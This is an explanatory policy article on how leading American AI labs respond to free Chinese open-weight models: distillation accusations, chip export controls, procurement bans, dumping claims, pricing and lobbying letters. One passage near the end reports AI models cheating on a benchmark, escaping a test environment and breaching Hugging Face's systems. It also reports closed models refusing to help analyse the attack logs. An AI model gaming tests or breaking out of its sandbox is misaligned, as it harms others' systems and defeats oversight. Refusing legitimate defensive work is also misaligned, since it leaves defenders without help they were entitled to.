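# How leading AI firms answer open-model rivals through policy: distillation charges, chip controls, government bans and the dumping argument

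## The challenge from free models and the four policy responses

OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money mainly by selling access to AI models that run on servers they control. Since January 2025, Chinese companies, above all DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have been giving away models that are nearly as good. The American firms can respond by improving their own models faster or by asking governments to act against their rivals. Four policy responses have been under discussion since 2025: charges that the rivals copied American models, tighter controls on AI chip exports, bans on Chinese models in government offices, and the claim that giving away state-subsidized models amounts to dumping.

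### How a closed model earns money

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A leader, meaning a firm at or near the front in capability that earns its money mainly by selling access, keeps the file private. Its customers pay either a subscription or a price per token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than a word, with a higher rate for the text they receive than for the text they send. Training costs the firm a great deal before the first sale, but running the model costs comparatively little per token. The firm therefore charges well above the running cost and uses the difference to pay for the training and for the next model. It can charge this much because nobody else can sell the model without its consent.

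An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. This is less than "open source" requires, since the developer may keep the training data and source code private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source calls for. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model and sell access to it. The host has no training costs to recover, so it can cut its price to the cost of running the model, and if it charges more, another host can undercut it. Taboga, of the Bank of Italy, argues in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that the cost of renting chips limited the price of DeepSeek's model and that no single vendor could set that price.

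Current prices show roughly how large the gap is. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 lists at $3 and $15. A coding job in which the model reads ten million tokens and writes one million would cost 10 × $8 + 1 × $40 = $120 with Fable and 10 × $3 + 1 × $15 = $45 at Moonshot's list price. Other companies also sell access to K3. OpenRouter's marketplace page *Kimi K3* listed 19 providers in late November 2026, and the cheapest for this job charged $0.276 and $9.60, for a total of $12.36. Unless that provider was selling at a loss, running K3 for the whole job costs it about $12 or less. A customer who thought the two models equally good would have little reason to pay Anthropic about $108 more.

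The example somewhat overstates K3's savings, because K3 uses more tokens than most models on the same task. On the test suite of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, it wrote about 130 million tokens, while the median model wrote about 63 million. Taboga therefore compares the cost of running the whole suite, which was $2,437 for K3 and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5, the version on sale at the time. By this measure K3 was 57% cheaper, where token prices alone would suggest 70%.

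Competition among hosts did not lower prices at once either. When Moonshot published the weights on July 27, 2026, seven companies offered K3 through OpenRouter, and most of them charged exactly what Moonshot did, as Willison noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Four months later, ten of the 28 listings still matched Moonshot's price, while nine were priced below 50 cents for input. The license may be part of the reason. A business that resells the model and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must first reach an agreement with Moonshot. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, that threshold is so low that almost every cloud platform in this trade exceeds it. Moonshot can presumably ask the large hosts for a cut, and they would then have to charge at least their running costs plus that cut to avoid a loss.

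Most customers also want more than tokens. They buy a coding agent or a chat assistant, with search, support and a contract that names who is liable, and switching suppliers takes work. Taboga argues that these extras protect the leaders even when the weights of an equally good model are free. His usage figures only partly support this. On OpenRouter, where switching models is easy, the share of traffic carried by closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Their weekly volume there still rose from 0.34 trillion tokens to 13.2 trillion, because total traffic on the site grew about a hundredfold. OpenRouter is one marketplace whose users can shop on price, so it probably exaggerates the shift.

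How long a leading firm can charge extra depends on how soon a free equivalent appears. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores, and on December 3, 2026 he put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind. Mozilla, using data from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average lag of about four months. A new closed model therefore has three or four months on the market before customers can get something close to it for little more than the running cost. Anthropic's price for Fable 5.2 was a 20% cut from $10 and $50. Free rivals may have contributed to that cut, though cheaper computing or competition with OpenAI would also explain it.

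### Distillation and export controls

Distillation means training a weaker model (the student) on the answers a stronger model (the teacher) gives to a large number of prompts. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, traces the method to a 2015 paper by Google researchers. Every large lab now uses it on its own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and academics distill commercial models for research, mostly without complaint from the owners. One common use today is producing training data in bulk.

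Distillation gives the student model's developer a shortcut through some stages of training, but not the teacher model's weights. The developer still needs its own model, the chips to train it and the rest of the training process. How much of the Chinese labs' progress came from distillation is disputed.

The dispute is over unauthorized distillation, in which a developer trains a competing model on a provider's answers in breach of its terms of service, for instance by using false accounts. Toner classes this as a breach of contract, while American officials have called it "theft". Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that the US government should punish the fraud but not ban distillation itself, partly because such a ban would be unenforceable when any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data.

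Export controls require a government license to supply certain countries or firms with listed goods or services, which here include advanced AI chips and remote access to them. The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that can receive controlled exports only with a license, which it usually refuses. These controls limit the computing power a Chinese lab has for training its next model and serving its customers, but they do not affect models that people have already downloaded. A shortage of computing power can constrain serving more than training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of releasing K3 because demand exceeded its capacity, though export controls may or may not have caused the shortage.

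### DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Two releases set off most of the lobbying. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, published R1 on January 20, 2025, under a license that allows broad reuse. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it was about level with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests. DeepSeek charged roughly one twenty-seventh of what OpenAI charged for o1-preview. It also put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, while Stanford's AI Index estimated $79 million for OpenAI's older GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Outside analysts doubted it, but investors believed enough of it to sell shares.

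Kimi K3 followed on July 16, 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and it ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index, level with Claude Opus 4.8 and behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In blind tests, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Over the full test suite, K3 was 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, 35% cheaper than Opus 4.8 and 57% cheaper than Fable 5. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* puts it at about $0.94 per task, similar to Sol. The Axios article's description of K3 as rivaling the best American systems "at a fraction of the cost" is therefore too generous. K3 was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared.

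The table gives Taboga's prices and his figures for the stock market around each release.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens, input / output | $0.55 / $2.19 | $3 / $15 |
| Price of a closed rival | $15 / $60 (o1-preview) | $5 / $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Trading days measured | January 24–27, 2025 | July 15–17, 2026 |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq-100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
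| SOX index of chip makers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese open-weight lab) | no data | −35.1% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but the losses fell on different companies. Taboga interprets R1 as news about how much computing AI would need, which hurt chip sellers. K3, in Taboga's reading, was news that another seller had arrived at the going price, which hurt other Chinese labs with little to offer besides a good model. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, both then unlisted, fell by 1.8% and 5.0% respectively, though trading may have been too thin to draw much from these moves.

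He rightly does not claim that the releases caused these moves. Oil was climbing in July 2026 because of the war with Iran, as Choe reported in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (2026). Chip stocks were already sliding too. Van Doorn (2026), in *19 (mostly) tech stocks that have fallen at least 25% in July*, put the index's loss for the month at 18.2%, about three times its fall in the two days around K3's release. Cheaper models did not shrink the demand for chips, despite the fear that R1 raised. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026.

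### Four ways to ask for protection

Economists use "protection" to mean any government measure that raises a rival's costs or shuts it out of a market, whatever its stated purpose. A ban that removes a real spying risk still protects domestic sellers.

Leading AI firms publish evidence that rivals copied their models through distillation and ask the government to help stop it, with sanctions if necessary. They also ask for stricter export controls on chips so that rivals have less computing power. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for both, along with mandatory safety tests, but denies that he ever sought a ban on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

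A procurement ban stops a government from buying or using a product but does not restrict private use. Texas was the first American state to ban DeepSeek this way, as Confino reported in *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices* (2025), because it worried that the app could pass user data to the Chinese state. That risk is much lower when an agency runs the downloaded weights on its own machines, because no data goes back to the developer.

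In trade law, dumping means exporting a product below its normal value, usually its price at home or its cost plus a profit. In AI, the charge is that state money lets Chinese labs give away models that American firms must charge for. Such support does exist, and Taboga lists state-guided investment funds, public computing centers and vouchers for computing power. He also warns against treating this support as proof that any particular price is subsidized.

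| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Taboga |
| February 4, 2025 | Australia bars DeepSeek products from federal systems | Taboga |
| February 6, 2025 | Two members of Congress plan a bill against DeepSeek on government devices | Confino |
| March 2025 | OpenAI, writing to the White House, calls DeepSeek state-subsidized | OpenAI's submission |
| June 25, 2025 | Senators introduce the No Adversarial AI Act, to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies | Taboga |
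| July 2025 | The Czech government restricts DeepSeek in state administration | Taboga |
| February 2026 | Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation | Taboga |
| July 16, 2026 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 | Axios |
| July 21–22, 2026 | The Treasury Secretary threatens sanctions, and the White House science adviser accuses Moonshot of copying Fable | Fedasiuk |
| July 24, 2026 | Nvidia and other firms publish a letter in defense of open weights | Taboga |
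| By September 2026 | Washington debates a ban and declines it | Mozilla |
| November 9, 2026 | Anthropic cuts the price of its top models by 20% | Franzen |

There was also a new US rule on chips in November 2026. The Senate bill had not become law by August. Officials and legislators took many of these steps themselves, and the leading AI firms do not all want the same thing. Google and OpenAI did not sign the July letter at first but later did, while Anthropic did not sign it.

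### Does protection replace the race?

A leading firm that gets protection still has to decide how hard to race, meaning how much to spend on research, computing power and new releases to pull ahead. It may spend less, because another month of lead earns less once the cheap rival is out of the market, and because lobbying has replaced some of the research. Protection is then a substitute for racing. Or the firm may race as hard as before, or harder, because the protected revenue pays for more chips and the other leaders have not slowed down. Protection is then a complement to racing, and the public gets both the race and the trade barrier.

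More hopefully, a firm with a more secure lead might use some of it to test a model for longer or delay its release, which it would be unlikely to risk with a free rival three months behind. Amodei's request for mandatory safety tests alongside chip controls is at least consistent with this possibility.

A firm that is making less effort and a firm that is being careful look much the same from outside, since both release models more slowly. They differ in how they use the extra time. Stated motives do not help much in telling them apart. Amodei has acknowledged that a ban on Chinese open models would shield companies like his from competition, and he insists that this was never his goal. Both statements can be true, and neither shows what Anthropic would do with that protection. Finding out would require comparing a protected firm's spending and releases with what the same firm would have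 done without protection, which nobody can observe.

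## The leading labs' case for government action

OpenAI and Anthropic justify their requests for government action mainly on national security grounds, but the same measures would also protect their sales. One way to distinguish these motives is to check whether the requested rules would also apply to the lab's own models. A lab that only wants to protect its revenue needs rules only for its rivals, but a lab that believes a model's capabilities make it dangerous should accept rules for its own models too, because the danger doesn't depend on who built the model.

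### OpenAI's submission of March 2025

On March 13, 2025, OpenAI responded to a White House request for ideas for an "AI Action Plan". Lehane (2025), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, spent most of the fifteen pages on other matters, such as relief from state AI laws, the right to train on copyrighted works and the building of data centers. He presented DeepSeek as a sign of how far America's lead had shrunk. He called it "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available", but cited no evidence of the subsidy or the control. He compared DeepSeek with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, and warned that the Chinese Communist Party could force it to tamper with its models, which would make them risky in critical infrastructure. He also warned that Chinese law could force DeepSeek to hand over user data.

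The ban comes five pages later, in the part on export rules. The Biden administration had sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American AI chips. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers and admit more countries to the first. Data centers in those countries would have to protect American technology, and Lehane said the security requirements "could include", among other things, a ban on "PRC-produced" equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, "and models that violate user privacy and create security risks".

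This wording could cover every Chinese model or only those that violate privacy. Only the narrow reading would let a German data center run R1 on its own machines, since that would send no user data to China. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI calls DeepSeek ‘state-controlled,’ calls for bans on ‘PRC-produced’ models*, found it unclear whether OpenAI meant DeepSeek's paid online service, its downloadable models or both. Either way, the item concerns data centers, so it would not stop people from running a Chinese model on their own computers.

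The headlines were much simpler. MLex's *OpenAI calls for US to ban AI models produced by China* (2025) appeared above a summary that said only that OpenAI was urging the government to consider a ban. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* specified in its first sentence that the ban would cover governments, the military and intelligence services. Lehane had instead proposed that data centers in allied countries have no dealings with the Chinese military or intelligence services, which may explain the mistake. OpenAI's own announcement of the proposals (2025) mentioned neither DeepSeek nor a ban.

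So the headlines presented one possible item in a list as OpenAI's main demand. The critics still had a point about the commercial purpose. In a separate list, which he said was meant to expand American market share, Lehane proposed "global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure". He also suggested that an AI supplier might get faster security approval for federal work if it was incorporated in the United States and had its own model in the top 20 of a recognized ranking. The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's manifesto* (2025) describes the submission as protectionism in "democratic garb".

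### Anthropic's position from January 2025 to July 2026

Anthropic began with chip controls. Shortly after R1's release, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the model did not weaken the case for them. Models improve fairly predictably as labs train them with more computing power, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. New techniques also lower the cost of reaching any given level of performance, by his estimate about fourfold a year. Labs spend the savings on larger training runs because a smarter model is worth so much to them. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which performed close to American models seven to ten months older, and V3's low cost was roughly in line with that trend.

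Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. American companies would have them, but China would not if the controls held. He thought smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of chips but would struggle to hide a hundred billion. He denied that the controls were "a way to duck the competition", since American companies would still have to build better models than Chinese ones. He also wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, and he took no position on whether they had distilled Western models.

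In its submission to the White House that March, Anthropic (2025) put national security measures first and public investment second. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* compares the filings. Anthropic warned that R1 gave out information about biological weapons even to users who said they meant harm. It also wanted the government to close a gap in the chip rules. Nvidia's H20 met the export limits but was still very good at generating text, and reasoning models learn partly from large amounts of text they generate during training. Google did not mention DeepSeek and worried that the export rules would hurt American cloud companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned that free models might threaten its own business.

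Anthropic added distillation to its case in February 2026, when it accused three Chinese labs of the practice, and it accused Alibaba in June. Reports emerged in July that American officials were considering banning US businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, and some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Amodei replied in a statement that Anthropic published on July 27. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for lasting military superiority or for repression. His second was that criminals or terrorists would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems, meaning they would not reliably do what people intend.

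A ban on Chinese weights in American businesses would help with neither, he argued. The Chinese army can use a model whether or not anyone publishes it, and terrorists are unlikely to be law-abiding American firms. He asked for three other measures:

- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and a crackdown on smuggling;
- action to deter industrial-scale distillation;
- mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

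OpenAI and Anthropic give four reasons between them for acting against Chinese labs. A reader can test each one by asking whether it would still hold if the rival were American or kept its weights private.

### Free-riding lowers the return on research

In a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs (quoted in Taipei Times, 2026). The charge rests on an old economic argument that a lab recovers its research costs only while customers cannot get an equally good model for less, and that copying shortens that period.

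*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been twelve to eighteen without distillation. That would mean distillation had halved the lead. In a hypothetical case, a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $100 million a month above its running costs until a cheap equivalent appears. A 15-month lead would earn the lab $1.5 billion, for a profit of $500 million, while a 7.5-month lead would earn it $750 million, for a loss of $250 million. A lab that foresaw the loss would not develop the model, and rivals would then have nothing to copy.

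Real customers do not all leave on the day an equivalent appears, so the example exaggerates the harm. Chhabra, an interested party, is also guessing that the lead would have been longer without copying. Investors have still taken the question seriously. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked Jay Ritter, an expert on stock market listings, how the Alibaba affair would affect Anthropic's plan to sell shares. Ritter thought it could make the company look strategically important, but that doubts about its future profits would probably matter more. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, was less worried because he thought large companies did not yet trust Chinese models enough to switch.

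The free-riding argument applies equally to an American rival. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) paraphrases Musk as testifying that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models "to some extent". Mahmood's written testimony to the House committee on China also lists xAI among the American companies that accuse Chinese firms of distilling their models. The argument still applies if the copier keeps its weights private, since it can take customers by selling access, though releasing the weights for free pushes the price down further.

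This is therefore an argument about revenue, but that does not make it a bad one, since governments grant patents for much the same reason. However, it would justify a rule against copying that applied to everyone, including Americans, and treated open weights the same as closed ones.

OpenAI's views on copyright make its position on distillation harder to defend. In the March 2025 submission, Lehane argued that AI companies should be free to train on copyrighted works because OpenAI's models learn patterns from them and create something new without reducing their commercial value. Distillation differs in that the new model competes directly with the one it learned from, and the copier may have broken a contract to get the data. But a newspaper that loses readers to a chatbot could make the same complaint about free-riding that OpenAI makes.

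### Copied models lose their safeguards

Companies that sell access to a model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and run checks on their servers to catch misuse. A lab that distills the model mostly wants useful answers about coding or reasoning, so it has little reason to collect refusals, and it gets none of the server checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) therefore concludes that the copy will probably lack the safeguards and that the danger grows if the copier publishes the weights. In April 2026, the White House made a stronger form of this argument. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols.

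But the danger comes from a capable model without safeguards, whether a lab copied it or built it through its own research. A lab that copies a model can add its own safeguards. If R1 helped people who wanted biological weapons, that was a fault in R1 however DeepSeek had trained it. The safety argument supports testing models more than punishing distillation.

The safety argument applies equally to American rivals, and Amodei accepted this in July 2026 when he wrote that it does not matter whether an open-weight model comes from China or anywhere else. The argument is weaker against a closed rival, which can watch how people use its model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, as a developer cannot do once it has published the weights.

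The companies disagree about how much open weights add to the danger. Those that signed a July 24 industry letter defending open weights argue that wide access helps defenders find and fix weaknesses. Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers gain more, and his main example is biology. Someone with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while a defense takes years even in the best case, as it did with the American program to develop Covid vaccines. He wants tests before release to settle the question.

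### An authoritarian state gains military capability

Anthropic gives this argument the most weight. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that leadership in AI would help decide whether the technology promotes democracy or repression. In January 2025, Amodei had argued that even if the United States and China had equally good AI, China would probably devote more of its talent and money to military uses. He added that AI systems might soon help build better ones, so a temporary lead could become lasting. He wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Chip controls cannot easily block one without the other, because the same chips can train a model for either purpose.

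The argument deliberately excludes American rivals but applies fully to closed Chinese ones. Amodei wrote that the most dangerous model might be one that a lab trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and security services. A lab that makes this argument can ask for different rules for Chinese and American companies without contradicting itself, but it should also be willing to give up Chinese customers and guard its own weights against theft. Anthropic sells no access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, which presumably costs it some revenue.

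In March 2025, OpenAI's case focused more on risks to people who use Chinese models. Its warning about user data concerns only DeepSeek's app and online service, and would apply equally if DeepSeek kept its weights private. Hidden tampering, however, would remain in the weights after a download. Lehane did not distinguish between these risks when he wrote that DeepSeek's users give up "their privacy and security".

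### Copying undoes chip controls

A simplified example in Amodei's essay helps explain the last argument. A training run costing $1 million produces a model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million solves 40%, and one costing $100 million solves 60%. If distillation made each dollar of computing ten times as effective (also an invented figure), a Chinese lab that could get only $10 million worth of computing would reach 60% instead of 40%, as if it had $100 million. The chip controls would still hold it back, but by much less. In his July statement, Amodei claimed only that copying could bring a Chinese lab to within a few months of the American ones, not that it could take the lab past them.

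Anthropic also argues that labs need advanced chips to distill on a large scale, so tighter chip controls would reduce distillation as well as ordinary training. It adds that people who do not know about the distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed.

In January 2025 Amodei credited DeepSeek's V3 to "genuine and impressive innovations" in engineering and to the normal fall in costs. By February 2026 Anthropic was attributing Chinese labs' advances in significant part to American models. It concluded from both explanations that the United States should tighten chip controls. The change in explanation may be justified, since Anthropic had by then traced suspicious accounts to the labs. But it is hard to tell what kind of Chinese progress Anthropic would accept as evidence against the controls.

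The argument applies to a closed Chinese rival but not to an American one, which can buy all the chips it can afford. It also depends on the military argument, because closing a gap in the chip controls is worthwhile only if the controls are worth having.

Chip controls also do not stop the copying itself. After the Alibaba accusation, Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, urged Congress to respond with "export controls on advanced American compute". Kevin Wolf, who used to run export administration at the Commerce Department, told Osmonbekov that sending questions to a model over the internet does not count as exporting the model. Washington could punish Alibaba by denying it chips, but under the rules of the time it could not use export controls to stop Alibaba from collecting Claude's answers.

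### Whom the requested rules would bind

| Lab and date | Request | Would it bind the lab itself? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | A ban on some Chinese equipment and models in allied data centers | No |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Possible extension of chip controls on China | No |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | No access to American AI for China and its close allies | Yes, it would rule out sales there |
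| OpenAI, March 2025 | Federal testing of advanced models | Only if OpenAI volunteered |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | Exemption from state rules on the security of advanced models | No, it would free OpenAI from them |
| Anthropic, July 2025 | Transparency standards for AI developers | Yes |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No powerful chips for China | No |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Action against industrial-scale distillation | Only if Anthropic copied rivals in this way |
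| Anthropic, July 2026 | Mandatory testing of capable models, open and closed | Yes |

Most of OpenAI's March 2025 requests look like those of a company protecting its revenue. It wanted the government to examine foreign models for hidden back doors, while testing would be voluntary for American companies. The one exception, the rule against supplying China, would have cost OpenAI little if it had few customers there.

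Anthropic's record is more mixed. The chip controls it requests cost Nvidia sales but cost Anthropic nothing, and might leave more chips for Anthropic to buy. The testing and transparency rules it requests would bind Anthropic itself. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* called for transparency a year before the dispute over Kimi K3. Amodei wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree to testing for biological weapons risks. If China did not agree, Anthropic could face delays that its Chinese rivals avoided.

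This is decent evidence that safety is part of Anthropic's motive, but not proof, because a testing requirement that applies to every company could still favor Anthropic. It already tests its models and has the staff for it, so a mandatory test would cost it less than it would cost a smaller company.

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used a rarely invoked power against Anthropic, according to a letter from five senators that the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) released. The order effectively forced the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models off the market on security grounds, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Amodei protested. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America* accuses him of "rules for thee, but not for me", because he had lobbied for export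 controls on other companies' chips. The charge is only partly fair, since a company can object to a sudden order against its own products and still want a regular test that every developer has to pass. No such test existed. The White House had set up a review of new models before release, but it was voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

### OpenAI's shift by July 2026

OpenAI was still accusing DeepSeek of copying in February 2026. In May, however, Lehane (2026) wrote to the leaders of Congress asking that the government secure a dedicated supply of chips and data centers, similar to its emergency oil reserve, so that it could run the most advanced models when national security required it. The request did not involve rivals, and granting it would also make the government a better customer for OpenAI.

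On July 23, as officials considered a ban on Chinese open-weight models, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "having more models is a good thing". The industry letter appeared the next day, and OpenAI was on the longer list of signatories that Microsoft published. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urges policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

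This was a change from OpenAI's position in March 2025, but a smaller one than it appears. Lehane had already written that month that the choice between open and closed models was a false one and that America needed both. The letter also treats distillation as a normal technique while condemning "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", so OpenAI could sign it without withdrawing its complaint against DeepSeek. The letter never mentions China, and nothing in it would stop OpenAI from asking again for a ban on some Chinese models in allied data centers.

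Forlini suggests a commercial reason for the shift. OpenAI had to work "very closely with the government", in Brockman's words, before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, weeks after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI may have worried that officials who can take a Chinese model off the market might do the same to an American one.

Anthropic had more direct experience of that risk, yet it was the only leading lab that declined to sign the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei rejected the letter's claims about safety, but he agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, and that illicit distillation should be addressed through targeted legal and commercial measures.

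## The case that this protects incumbents

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI from outside the government, wrote on July 19, 2026 that the leading closed labs were "already a duopoly" by revenue and wanted the government to remove their open-source competition. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) includes the remark, along with an unnamed source's claim that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies bring the administration an idea for banning open models. That claim is hard to assess because "allies" could mean almost anyone and Anthropic denies ever asking for such a ban.

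Sacks has long warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest companies shape public safety rules to keep competitors out. Many people who share this worry oppose any restriction on open models. Others would punish Chinese labs that lied to get access to American models, but would leave distillation and open models legal.

### The July 2026 letters

On July 22, the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Michael Kratsios on behalf of nearly 200 companies, including the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. The association warned that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would kill hundreds of start-ups and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (2026). It asked instead for safeguards against specific risks.

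The larger companies published their own letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, two days later. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, and Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. By August 3 there were more than 270. The letter's argument is largely about cost and control. A company can run cheap models for routine work and pay for the most capable ones only when a problem needs them. A company that runs a downloaded model itself keeps its data and its improvements and does not depend on one supplier. The signatories, several of which sell computing power, also asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to it.

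DoorDash, one of the signatories, already plans to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider and send routine analysis to Chinese open-weight models, according to Fortune (2026).

The signatories admit that modified copies of open models are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. An incident from the same month gives them some support. OpenAI models trying to cheat on a benchmark broke out of a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack logs, closed commercial models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. According to China Daily's *Closed-model protection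 call due to anxiety of competition* (2026), the investigators finished the work with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Zhipu AI.

But this is only one case, and closed labs could avoid a repeat by relaxing their refusals for vetted defenders. Attackers can download Zhipu's models too. A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China cited an American lab's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The lab rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

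A ban would not take the weights away from those attackers. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that restrictions would stop American security researchers from examining Chinese models while everyone else still could. The extent of this problem depends on the rule, since a ban on commercial use could exempt research. But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to all Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026).

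### How a ban could raise prices

Lindy.ai, a San Francisco start-up, sells AI assistants that handle email and arrange meetings. By mid-2026 it was spending more on Anthropic's models than on the salaries of its more than two dozen employees. It switched to DeepSeek V4, and its founder, Flo Crivello, told NPR that its AI running costs fell to a tenth. *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology, American startups are picking up* (Li, 2026) retells the story in Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine with an obvious interest in it, but the figures come from Crivello. They show how much money is at stake for such a company, but not that Lindy would have failed without DeepSeek, since it was gaining customers while still paying for Anthropic's models.

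The critics' fear is that a ban would take away the alternative that limits what a closed lab can charge. Suppose a Chinese open-weight model can do a job for $40, and a customer would pay $20 extra for the better work of a closed American model. The American lab can charge at most $60. If a ban leaves only one alternative, a second closed model that is just as good and costs $100, the first lab can charge nearly $100. But if an American open-weight model matches the Chinese one and costs $45, the lab can charge only $65. The ban then costs the customer $5 instead of $40. (These figures are invented.)

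The harm therefore depends on which alternatives would remain. The House committees concluded that the United States has no open-weight model that competes with the Chinese ones at the price and performance customers want. This is better evidence than the start-ups' own letter, because the committees favor tougher action against Chinese labs and have little reason to overstate the quality of their models. American companies are trying to fill the gap. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, released its first open-weight model in July, and Nvidia and OpenAI have also released some. Reflection AI, valued at $25 billion, had yet to release anything, according to Axios' *The call for U.S. open sourced players* (2026).

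Closed American models also compete with each other. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* describes a price war in July 2026 in which Meta and SpaceX, as well as Moonshot, released cheap new models within eight days. A ban probably would not let two or three firms set prices as they liked, at least while Meta and SpaceX keep undercutting them. It might even hurt the leading labs. Axios points out that higher prices would slow adoption, so the labs might earn more on each job but sell fewer.

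Start-ups have another reason to want a model they can run themselves, since no supplier can cut off a model they have already downloaded. Labs that sell models also sell applications, such as coding agents, and so compete with their own customers. Brookings recounts that in mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. Refusing to supply a rival is ordinary commercial behavior, but Windsurf's product depended on Anthropic's decision.

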